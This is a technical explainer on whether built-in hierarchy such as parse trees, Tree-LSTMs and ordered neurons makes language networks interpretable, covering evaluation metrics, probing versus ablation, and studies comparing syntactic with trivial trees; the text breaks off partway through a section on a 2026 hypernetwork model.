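# Hierarchical structure built into recurrent and tree-structured neural networks, and whether it makes them interpretable

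## Trees, recurrent networks and tests of interpretability

The grammar of a sentence groups its words into phrases, and those phrases into larger phrases. Most neural networks that process language have no part that corresponds to this grouping. They turn words into vectors (lists of numbers) and pass the vectors through layers of learned weights, and nobody can tell by looking at a vector which phrase a given number belongs to. Some researchers have therefore built this hierarchy into their networks. Some of these networks must combine words in the order a parse tree gives, some keep part of their memory for long phrases and part for short ones, and some learn where one segment ends and the next begins. Their designers mostly want better accuracy or generalisation, but many also claim that the hierarchy makes the network interpretable, so that a person can see how it has analysed its input.

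### Trees and how to compare them

Take the sentence *Write an essay quickly*. The words *an essay* form a unit, since *it* can stand in their place. *Write an essay* forms a larger unit, since *do so* can stand in for that. A constituency tree records such nested phrases:

```
              .
            /   \
           .     quickly
         /   \
     Write    .
            /   \
          an     essay
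```

In brackets, the same tree is ((Write (an essay)) quickly). The grouping affects a sentence's meaning. *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (Williams, Drozdov and Bowman, 2017) gives the example *I saw the man with the telescope*, in which the man has the telescope if *with the telescope* groups with *man*, but the speaker looked through it if the phrase groups with *saw the man*.

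A dependency tree has no phrases. It links each word to the word it depends on, its head, and one word, the root, has no head:

```
Write
 ├─ essay
 │    └─ an
 └─ quickly
```

Either kind of tree may come from human annotators or from a parser, a program that assigns trees to sentences; both count here as supplied structure. Induced structure is a tree that the network works out itself, with no annotated trees in its training. The danger with induced trees is that the network may settle on a fixed rule that ignores syntax altogether. Three such trivial trees keep coming up:

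```
left-branching     (((Write an) essay) quickly)
right-branching    (Write (an (essay quickly)))
balanced           ((Write an) (essay quickly))
```

Bracketing F1 measures how closely a predicted constituency tree matches a reference tree. Precision $P$ is the share of predicted phrases that the reference also contains, recall $R$ is the share of reference phrases that the prediction contains, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. The left-branching tree above has three phrases: *Write an*, *Write an essay* and the whole sentence. The reference also has three phrases and shares two of these, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and F1 is 67. The right-branching and balanced trees share only the whole sentence with the reference and each score 33. Evaluators who leave out the whole sentence, because every tree contains it, would give the three trees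 50, 0 and 0 respectively.

A network that always splits phrases in two cannot reach an F1 of 100 against a reference tree that splits any phrase into three or more parts. For example, the reference (Write (an essay) quickly) has two phrases. The binary tree drawn first finds both but adds a third, so recall is 1, precision is 2/3 and F1 is 80. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) therefore scores its binary trees against references converted to binary form as well as the original ones.

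The toy sentence also makes left-branching trees look better than they do on real text. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2018) report baseline F1 scores in *Ordered Neurons* for the standard *Wall Street Journal* test set of the Penn Treebank, a corpus parsed by hand. Right-branching trees score 39.8, balanced trees 24.5, random trees 18.4 and left-branching trees 9.0. On sentences of ten words or fewer, right-branching trees score 56.6. Induced trees with an F1 of 40 on the standard test set therefore do about as well as always branching right, a rule that requires no knowledge of English beyond its branching direction.

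The usual measure for dependency trees is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words given the correct head. In the example, the rule "the head is always the next word" is right for *an* and wrong for the other three words, so its UAS is 25.

### Recurrent networks, LSTMs and attention

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each word to the next. Liu, Xu and Song (2025), in *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the update as

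$$h_t = g(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for word $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, $W$ and $U$ are learned weight matrices that stay the same at every step, and $g$ squashes each number into a fixed range. After the last word, the hidden state has to stand for the whole sentence. In practice the plain version trains badly on long sequences. The training signal passes through $U$ once per step on its way back to the early words, and over many steps it tends to shrink to nothing or blow up.

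The LSTM (long short-term memory) eases this with a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates that control it:

$$f_t = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$\hat{c}_t = \tanh(U_c h_{t-1} + W_c x_t + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \hat{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each memory cell is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\hat{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result passes to the hidden state. If a cell holds 0.8 and has a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.1 and a candidate value of −0.5, its new content is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.67. A cell whose forget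 gate stays near 1 can hold a value across many words.

Some cells may therefore end up tracking a whole clause and others a single word, but the equations don't determine which. Every operation on the cell state works on each entry separately, so shuffling the cells, and the rows and columns of the weight matrices to match, would leave the network's outputs exactly the same. Neighboring cells thus have no special relation to each other. Shen and colleagues likewise object that the gates act on each neuron independently and so leave no hierarchy between neurons to discern. Their own network, ON-LSTM, ties the gates together so that the cells have a fixed order.

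One can also leave the chain behind and follow a tree. A recursive network, in the terminology of Liu and colleagues, computes the vector of a phrase from the vectors of its parts:

$$x_{\text{phrase}} = \sigma(W_L x_{\text{left}} + W_R x_{\text{right}} + b).$$

The right-hand side is a simple composition function, which the network applies at every node from the words upward. Over the left-branching tree, it first combines *Write* with *an*, then adds *essay*, then *quickly*. A recurrent network does more or less the same without a tree, so a network that induces only left-branching trees gains very little from them.

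Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, have no running state of this sort. In an attention layer, each word has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, all computed from its current representation. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the word's new representation is the weighted sum of the value vectors. An attention mask blocks pairs of words by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Models that predict the next word use a mask to hide all later words. A mask can also impose a tree, for instance by letting *an* attend to *essay* but not to *quickly*. StructFormer, one of the models that Arps and colleagues compare, uses a softer version. It estimates the probability that one word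 is the head of another and uses these probabilities to scale attention up or down.

### Scoring a language model's grammar

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words. The standard measure of how well it does so is perplexity, which Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, define for a test text of $N$ words as

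$$\text{PPL} = p(w_1, w_2, \dots, w_N)^{-1/N}.$$

A model that gave every word a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50, as though it were choosing among fifty equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, but it depends on vocabulary, topic and stock phrases as well as grammar, so a model can lower its perplexity without improving on grammar. On Hu and colleagues' largest training corpus, which had 42 million tokens, an LSTM had a perplexity of 57 and a network trained on parse trees had 70, but the LSTM came last among the neural models in their tests of grammar.

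Those tests use minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the point of grammar being tested. The largest such collection for English is BLiMP, by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, generated from templates and grouped into 12 phenomena. One pair is *These casseroles disgust Kayla* and *These casseroles disgusts Kayla*. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time, and GPT-2, a Transformer language model from 2019, scored 81.5%. A model that predicts each word from only the preceding four scored 61.2% overall, but 79.5% on irregular verb forms such as *Aaron broke the unicycle* against *Aaron broken the unicycle*. A model can therefore do well on part of BLiMP without using tree structure, and the averages can hide this.

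The SG (syntactic generalisation) suites of Hu and colleagues are stricter. They compare surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, at one critical word or region across several versions of a sentence. One suite uses *The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home*. Readers take *kicked* for the main verb, so *found* surprises them. Replacing *kicked* with *forgotten* removes the ambiguity, and so does writing *who was kicked*. A model passes the item only if each change makes *found* less surprising, and if changing the verb has a smaller effect when *who was* is present. Because a model must meet several conditions at once, chance is about 25% across the suites. Current papers such as *GiLT* (2026), on a Transformer augmented with dependency graphs, average the pass rates over six classes of phenomena to get a single SG score.

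### Three claims behind the word "interpretable"

A designer who calls a hierarchical network interpretable may only mean that a person can read a structure off it. The test is a readout, a fixed procedure that turns something inside the network into a tree, for example by taking the most probable head for each word. If the network was given a parse, the claim is true but nearly trivial, because the readout returns that same parse. The claim is more informative if the network induced the tree itself, though the readout still doesn't show whether the tree makes sense.

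A bolder claim is that the structure matches the analysis linguists would give, and that the network learns the same structure when it is retrained from a different random start. Researchers can test this by using F1 or UAS to compare the network's trees with reference trees and with trees from other training runs. Both comparisons are needed. Linguists still disagree about the right grammar for English, and reference trees often come from parser software, so a low F1 against them might mean that the network has found a good analysis of its own. But Williams and colleagues argue that in that case, repeated runs should find roughly the same analysis. They measure this by computing F1 between the trees from every pair of runs. The baseline is 32.6, the score for randomly built trees compared with one another on their data. Trees built by the balanced rule score 100 against one another, so high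 consistency is meaningful only when the trees also differ from trivial ones.

The most important claim for explaining the network's behaviour is that its output depends on the structure. An ablation can test this by removing or replacing part of the model or its internal state and measuring what changes. With a built-in tree, the natural ablation is to substitute a trivial tree. Making this substitution in a trained network shows whether that network relies on the tree it is given, while training a new network on trivial trees shows whether syntax helps with the task at all. Results on this second question vary. *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (2018) reports that trivial trees give better results than syntactic ones in sentence encoders, while *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that trivial trees give worse perplexity and much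 worse SG scores.

One of these claims can easily be true without the other, since a network could produce perfect textbook parses and ignore them, or depend heavily on a left-branching tree that no linguist would accept. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a related distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They imagine a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that sounds right but is wrong about the model, which may be worse than no explanation. On their view, human labels can only measure plausibility, so a high F1 against a treebank would be evidence of plausibility and not of faithfulness. They also warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable"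 needs verification like any other. That is a reasonable demand to make of these networks. They further argue, also reasonably, that faithfulness comes in degrees, so an ablation should measure how far the output moves and on which inputs.

### Why a linear probe does not show use

Ordinary language models have no tree to read off, so researchers look for one with probes. A linear probe is a small classifier, trained separately, that predicts some property from a network's internal vector $h$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the form as

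$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h + b_{\text{probe}}).$$

A common variant for syntax learns a linear map that makes the squared distance between two words' vectors approximate the number of links between them in the dependency tree. In the example, the squared distance should be 1 between *an* and *essay*, and 3 between *an* and *quickly*. A tree built from the shortest distances then serves as the network's parse.

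A successful linear probe shows that a network's internal vector encodes the information in linear form, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the vector has two entries, $a$ and $b$, and the network's output layer multiplies $b$ by zero. If $b$ is 1 at the start of every phrase and 0 elsewhere, a probe will detect phrase starts perfectly, but deleting $b$ will not change the output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that the original model and the probe are trained in separate steps, and that the probe's score does not show what the model does with the vector.

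Real networks can also encode information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. Yet a small nonlinear probe recovered tense from one of the LSTM networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers trained LSTM networks with randomly initialised word vectors instead, tense accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%.

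Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether language models whose vectors yield better parse trees also do better on BLiMP. Across 32 models, scores from the distance probe explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even for single links, such as the one from subject to verb in an agreement test, the probe's success matched the model's only 40–60% of the time. A good probe score is therefore not enough to conclude that a model is good at grammar. However, the study compared models without intervening in any of them, so it cannot prove that a given model ignores its syntax.

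Interventions in recent models show that a probe can find something the model uses, but we can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether it has. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into separate features and ablated those that a probe for truthfulness relied on. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds parent–child relations between concepts linearly decodable in all four models it covers. The same directions had a fair amount of control over the predicted words in two Llama models, but often had little in Qwen3 14B.

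*Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), is the case closest to syntax trees. They worked on BERT, a Transformer trained to fill in missing words. To erase a property from its final vectors, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Before the erasure, a probe could tell where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. BERT's word predictions were 94.0% correct before the erasure and 94.2% correct afterwards. When the target word was hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them at the end.

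Ablation needs controls, because a network may fail simply from the damage. Elazar and colleagues therefore also deleted equal numbers of random directions. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy to 62%, while the random deletion lowered it only to 90%. Erasing dependency labels (subject, object and so on) lowered it to 7%, and they consider these labels important for word prediction. But that erasure removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, and deleting 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12%, so the drop to 7% is hardly any evidence on its own. Giving the labels back and retraining the last step restored accuracy to 74%, which is some support for their interpretation.

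## Tree-LSTM: composing words along a supplied parse

When a network computes along a supplied parse, its tree is already known, so researchers don't need a probe to find it. Each phrase in the parse has its own vector, and if a classifier turns that vector into a label, a person can check the label against the phrase. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) made such checks possible for sentiment by introducing the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The treebank contains the parse trees of 11,855 sentences from film reviews, and crowd workers rated the sentiment of all 215,154 phrases in those trees. The usual version of the sentiment classification task has five classes, from very negative to very positive.

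Their own model, the Recursive Neural Tensor Network, computes the vector $p$ of a phrase from the vectors $a$ and $b$ of its two parts:

$$p = \tanh(z^{\top} V z + Wz), \qquad z = [a; b].$$

Here $z$ is $a$ and $b$ placed end to end, and $V$ holds one weight matrix for each entry of $p$. Without the term in $V$, this would be a weighted sum followed by squashing, the simplest kind of composition function. The term in $V$ adds products of entries of $a$ and $b$, which helps with negation. In a weighted sum, *not* shifts the result in the same direction whether the next word is *good* or *terrible*, while a product can change sign depending on the next word.

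The training signal can fade on its way down the tree from the root to the words, a problem plain recurrent networks also have.

### The Tree-LSTM equations

Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, dealt with this with the Tree-LSTM, which gives each node of the tree an LSTM memory cell. An ordinary LSTM has one previous state at each step, so it needs one forget gate. A tree node may have several children, so the Tree-LSTM has a separate forget gate for each child and can keep most of one child's memory while discarding most of another's. *Long Short-Term Memory Over Tree Structures* (2015) proposed a similar network at about the same time and also tested it on the sentiment treebank.

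There are two versions. The child-sum version suits dependency trees, in which a word can have any number of dependents. For a node $j$ with children $C(j)$ and input word $x_j$, it computes

$$\tilde{h}_j = \sum_{k \in C(j)} h_k$$
$$i_j = \sigma(W^{(i)} x_j + U^{(i)} \tilde{h}_j + b^{(i)})$$
$$f_{jk} = \sigma(W^{(f)} x_j + U^{(f)} h_k + b^{(f)})$$
$$o_j = \sigma(W^{(o)} x_j + U^{(o)} \tilde{h}_j + b^{(o)})$$
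$$u_j = \tanh(W^{(u)} x_j + U^{(u)} \tilde{h}_j + b^{(u)})$$
$$c_j = i_j \circ u_j + \sum_{k \in C(j)} f_{jk} \circ c_k$$
$$h_j = o_j \circ \tanh(c_j).$$

The vector $u_j$ is the new candidate content, and the other symbols have the same roles as in an ordinary LSTM. The input, output and candidate equations take only the sum of the children's hidden states, so the order of the children makes no difference.

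The N-ary version suits constituency trees, in which each node has at most $N$ children in a fixed order. It replaces the sum with separate weights for each position:

$$i_j = \sigma\Big(W^{(i)} x_j + \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} U^{(i)}_{\ell} h_{j\ell} + b^{(i)}\Big)$$
$$f_{jk} = \sigma\Big(W^{(f)} x_j + \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} U^{(f)}_{k\ell} h_{j\ell} + b^{(f)}\Big)$$

The equations for $o_j$ and $u_j$ change in the same way as the one for $i_j$, and those for $c_j$ and $h_j$ stay the same. In a constituency tree only the leaves have words, so only the leaves use $x_j$. The forget gate for child $k$ now depends on all the children, so the number of weights grows with $N^2$. Tai and colleagues convert constituency trees to binary form and use $N = 2$. If every node has exactly one child, both versions reduce to the ordinary LSTM.

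### "Not very good", node by node

The phrase *not very good* has the constituency tree (not (very good)). In this illustration with made-up numbers, one memory cell is positive for praise and negative for criticism, and the output gates are all 1. The cell is 0 for *not* and *very*, which express no sentiment on their own.

| Node | Kept from right child | New content | Cell | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
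| good | (a leaf) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| very good | 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| not very good | 0.1 × 1.12 = 0.11 | 0.9 × (−0.6) = −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.40 |

At the top node, *not* lowers the forget gate for *very good* to 0.1. Other entries of the hidden state of *not* mark it as a negation, and they affect this gate through the weights $U^{(f)}_{21}$. The sentiment classifier could then label *good* positive, *very good* very positive and the whole phrase negative. If it labeled *very good* correctly but the whole phrase incorrectly, a person would know that the error arose where *not* was combined with *very good*.

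A dependency tree would give a different trace. *Not* and *very* both depend on *good*, so there is a node for each of these two words and one for the whole phrase, but none for *very good*. The network never computes a vector for *very good*, so nobody can read that phrase's sentiment from it. The parser's grammar therefore limits what people can inspect, and it also limits the training data. Tai and colleagues had about 319,000 labelled nodes for their constituency trees but only about 150,000 for their dependency trees, partly because 9% of the dependency nodes matched no phrase in the treebank.

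### What a person can read, and what the gates might show

Tai and colleagues also suggest that a Tree-LSTM can learn to preserve "sentiment-rich children", or to open its input gate for a verb and close it for a determiner such as *the*. If so, gate values would show which words and phrases matter. The equations allow this behavior, but the paper's evidence consists of accuracy scores and examples of sentences that the network treats as similar, which don't establish that trained gates work this way.

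Those scores slightly favour trees. In an early version of the paper, the constituency Tree-LSTM classified 50.6% of sentences correctly on the five-class task, compared with 49.1% for a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions, and 45.8% for an ordinary LSTM. When they only had to tell positive from negative, the three scored almost the same, at 86.9%, 86.8% and 86.7%. On a second task, rating how closely two sentences are related in meaning, the dependency Tree-LSTM's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.868, compared with 0.857 for the bidirectional LSTM.

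Tai and colleagues also trained sequential LSTMs on the same phrase labels, running them over each phrase separately. However, an LSTM that reads *not very good* from left to right never computes the vector it would give to *very good* alone, so its label for *very good* does little to explain how it labels the whole phrase. In the constituency Tree-LSTM, the top node receives the state of *very good* and nothing else about those two words, so the intermediate label describes a state that the network uses. This advantage for interpretability follows from the architecture, without any experiment. But it would hold equally for a tree unrelated to grammar, and it doesn't explain how the composition function works.

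### Explaining a network that does arithmetic

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, studied the composition function on a task in which every phrase has an exact meaning. Their "sentences" are bracketed sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)), with whole numbers from −10 to 10. The recursive network received the brackets as a tree and, at each node, combined two numbers and the operator between them, using a plain composition function and vectors with two entries. It was trained to decide which of two expressions had the larger value, or whether they were equal. Six of the eight trained networks reached 98–99% accuracy, while the other two stayed at chance.

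Because the tree fixes the order of the operations, Hupkes and colleagues only had to explain a single step, which they did by plotting it:

1. The weights project the left-hand and right-hand numbers onto two nearly perpendicular lines, and project *plus* and *minus* in roughly opposite directions.
2. The network adds the three projections and a constant. The result lies near one axis for an addition and near the other for a subtraction.
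3. The tanh function squashes the result onto a vertical line for additions or a horizontal line for subtractions.

When these results become inputs to the next operation, the weights project them back onto the original two perpendicular lines, so the same step can repeat all the way up the tree.

Hupkes and colleagues also trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are recurrent networks similar to LSTMs but without a separate cell state. The GRUs read each expression one symbol at a time, including the brackets, so it was not obvious what they computed at each point. Hupkes and colleagues compared two strategies. In the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), a network that works out each bracket separately should hold −1 after reading the 3, while one that keeps a running total should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. They trained linear probes to predict each strategy's values from the hidden state of their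 best GRU. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket strategy. However, the running total fitted poorly on right-branching expressions, which their account of the strategy does not explain. As with any probe, the result also does not prove that the GRU uses the encoded values in its calculations.

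The supplied tree showed which operations the recursive network performed. Working out how it performed them depended on having vectors small enough to plot on a page, and Hupkes and colleagues say the method becomes impractical as the vectors grow. Tai and colleagues' Tree-LSTMs have about 150 entries in each memory cell, and their composition function is about as opaque as any other layer of that size.

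### Trees and generalisation

Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015), in *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, used an artificial language of logic to examine whether the tree also changes what a network learns. Its sentences are built from six variables and the words *and*, *or* and *not*, and the network must identify which of seven logical relations, such as entailment or contradiction, holds between two sentences. Only the brackets show what each *not* applies to. Three tree networks, one of them a Tree-LSTM, received the brackets as a tree, while an ordinary LSTM received them as words.

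The LSTM learned to use the brackets, but less well than the tree networks. With training sentences of up to six connectives, the tree networks had an overall accuracy of 98.4–98.9% and the LSTM 94.8%. The difference was clearer on sentences longer than any in training. When training stopped at four connectives, the LSTM's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points between sentences with four connectives and those with five, while the worst tree network's fell by 4.4. When training went up to six connectives, which also raised the number of examples from 90,000 to 160,000, the LSTM's accuracy fell by only 3 points on sentences with seven. A sequence network can therefore learn to handle recursive structure, given enough data, but the tree makes it easier.

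In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) give stronger evidence that a supplied tree affects generalisation. They trained networks on examples that two rules could explain, then tested them on sentences where the rules give different results. In one task, the network turns a statement into a question. Given *Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle*, an English speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, giving *Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?* A network that has learned to move the first auxiliary would begin with *Don't*. In the other task, the network changes past-tense sentences to the present. In *my zebra by the yaks swam*, the verb should become *swims*, to agree with *zebra*, but a network that makes verbs agree with the nearest noun would write *swim*.

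All these networks have an encoder, which turns the input sentence into a vector, and a decoder, which produces the output sentence from that vector. The table gives the share of test sentences on which the network chose the right first word or the right main verb. Each figure is the median of 100 training runs.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, no parse | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GRU, correct parse written as brackets | 0.35 | 0.00 |
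| Tree encoder and decoder, right-branching trees | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tree encoder and decoder, correct parses | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The two middle rows test the parse information and the tree-shaped network separately, and neither was enough without the other. The correct tree biased the network toward hierarchical rules, but clear evidence could override that bias. When McCoy and colleagues added questions that followed the move-the-first-auxiliary rule to the training data, the tree network learned that rule perfectly.

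Tai and colleagues' Tree-LSTM is only an encoder, whereas McCoy and colleagues' successful network also had a tree-based decoder and received the correct parse of the output sentence. A network with a tree encoder and an ordinary decoder scored 0.13 on questions. One with an ordinary encoder and a tree decoder scored 0.90, but it didn't reproduce ordinary test sentences correctly. The results therefore support using trees throughout a network much more strongly than adding one to the encoder alone.

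McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation probably requires syntactic structure in the architecture. That conclusion has not held up for Transformers, which can learn to generalise hierarchically without a built-in tree. Early tests, including *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), found that they too preferred the simpler, linear rules. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) then trained ordinary Transformers on the same two tasks for 300,000 steps and found that they began to generalise hierarchically long after they had mastered the training data. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced much of the difference to the training objective. Of the five objectives they compared, only language modelling, which has the network predict the input sentence as well as the output, led to hierarchical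 generalisation consistently across tasks.

### Replacing parses with trivial trees

Unlike some artificial tasks, most language tasks don't require syntax, including those on which Tree-LSTMs had earned their reputation. In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the parses were responsible for the models' good performance. They trained binary Tree-LSTMs on constituency parses and on trivial trees (balanced, left-branching or right-branching), and averaged the results of five runs. A Tree-LSTM that learns its trees from the task did no better overall than those given trivial trees.

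In five of the ten tasks, the network classifies a sentence by news topic, by whether it is a positive or negative Amazon review, by the review's star rating, by type of encyclopedia entry, or by the relation between two marked nouns, such as *apartment* and *kitchen*. In two more, it decides whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, or which kind of conjunction links them. In the remaining three, a decoder uses the encoder's vector to write a paraphrase, a Chinese translation or a copy of the original sentence (auto-encoding). These three are scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, and the others by accuracy in percent.

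| Task | Parse | Balanced | Left-branching | Right-branching | Bidirectional LSTM, no tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 92.0 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Review, positive or negative | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| Review, star rating | 49.6 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
| Encyclopedia category | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Relation between nouns | 68.6 | 69.6 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 67.4 |
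| Inference | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Conjunction | 53.4 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
| Paraphrase | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| Translation | 22.2 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| Auto-encoding | 72.9 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 67.0 |

The best trivial tree beats the parse on seven tasks, ties on two and loses on one by 0.1 points. Most of these differences are too small to matter, and picking the best of three trivial trees slightly overstates how well they do. The gap is large only in auto-encoding, so the safest conclusion is that the parse didn't help.

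The parse also gave little or no advantage when Shi and colleagues removed the bidirectional LSTM underneath the tree, which had let each word's vector reflect the rest of the sentence before the tree combined the vectors. The parse's biggest lead over the best trivial tree was then 0.3 points, and in auto-encoding it trailed by 44.3 to 54.7.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to the number of compositions between each word and the root. In a balanced tree over 32 words, every word passes through five compositions, while in a left-branching tree the first word passes through 31, and each one can lose information. To test this explanation, they generated random trees by repeatedly splitting off either a single word or half of the remaining words. As they made even splits more common, the trees became shallower and scores rose on all three tasks they tried (noun relations, translation and auto-encoding).

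Right-branching trees are as deep as left-branching ones, so depth cannot explain why they do best at writing sentences. What differs is which words are close to the root. A right-branching tree puts the first words there, and the decoder writes from left to right, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Shi and colleagues measured how much each word affects the sentence vector $s$ by adding up the absolute gradients,

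$$J(s, w) = \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial w_j} \right|,$$

where $w$ is the word's vector. In the right-branching and balanced networks, the first words of the sentence had a large effect. In left-branching networks and bidirectional LSTMs, the last words had a large effect too. These patterns were stable, with correlations above 0.92 between training runs.

Results with self-attentive pooling also fit this account. This method makes the sentence vector a weighted sum of all the hidden states, so every word has a short path to it whatever the tree. On the noun-relation task, adding it brought the networks with parses, with each of the trivial trees and with no tree all to between 72.1% and 72.5%. But it lowered auto-encoding scores for all of them, so it is not a general substitute for a tree.

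On these ten tasks, a network that groups words by counting them does about as well as a Tree-LSTM that follows a textbook parse. So when a Tree-LSTM outperforms an LSTM, that does not show that it does better because it understands the phrases. The parse accurately records the order in which the network combined the words, but it is a poor explanation of the network's success.

Shi and colleagues' experiments do not rule out other benefits of parse trees. They trained a new network for each kind of tree, so they did not test whether a network trained on parses would still work if given balanced trees. It might well fail, since its weights have adapted to syntactic phrases. Their test sentences also resemble the training sentences, whereas Bowman and colleagues and McCoy and colleagues tested structures that were absent from the training data. None of the ten tasks has labels for individual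 phrases. On the sentiment treebank, which has such labels, a balanced tree would make the network harder to interpret, because many of its nodes would cover strings such as *the film is not*, which have no human label to compare with. Shi and colleagues say that they are not calling parse trees useless, but suggest that recurrent networks may learn enough syntax from the task to make the parser redundant.

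Another way to isolate the effect of the tree is to leave the network untrained. In *Neural Language Priors*, Enguehard, Busbridge and colleagues (2019) kept a Tree-LSTM and the LSTM beneath it at their random initial weights and trained only a classifier on top. On seven of eight tasks, the Tree-LSTM did about as well as a random projection of the word vectors, which ignores word order. On the eighth, classifying questions by type, it reached 90.3%, compared with 88.5% for the projection and 89.2% for a random LSTM. The network mostly has to be trained to benefit from a parse.

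### A recursive hypernetwork from 2026

Tree-LSTMs apply the same composition function to every kind of phrase, although combining an adjective with a noun may call for something different from combining a subject with a verb. Later versions let the function vary. The most recent, by Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026), in *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates some of the parameters of another network. Two Tree-LSTMs climb the same constituency parse. The smaller one composes a syntactic vector $X$ with 64 entries, starting from the grammatical categories of the words. The larger composes a semantic vector $E$ with 1,024 entries, starting from word vectors taken from an existing model such as RoBERTa, a Transformer similar to BERT. For a parent $p$ with children $l$ and $r$,

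$$X_p = \oplus(X_l, X_r), \qquad E_p = \otimes(E_l, E_r; X_p).$$

The second operation uses the syntactic vector to scale the outputs of the semantic network's weights, so a noun phrase and a verb phrase can have different composition functions.

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher parsed 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with an existing parser, so no human had to label the phrases. They trained the network on six tasks at every node. Three use the syntactic vector to predict the node's own category, its sibling's category and whether the node is a left or right child. The other three use the semantic vector to reproduce the node's text, reproduce its sibling's text and predict left or right again.

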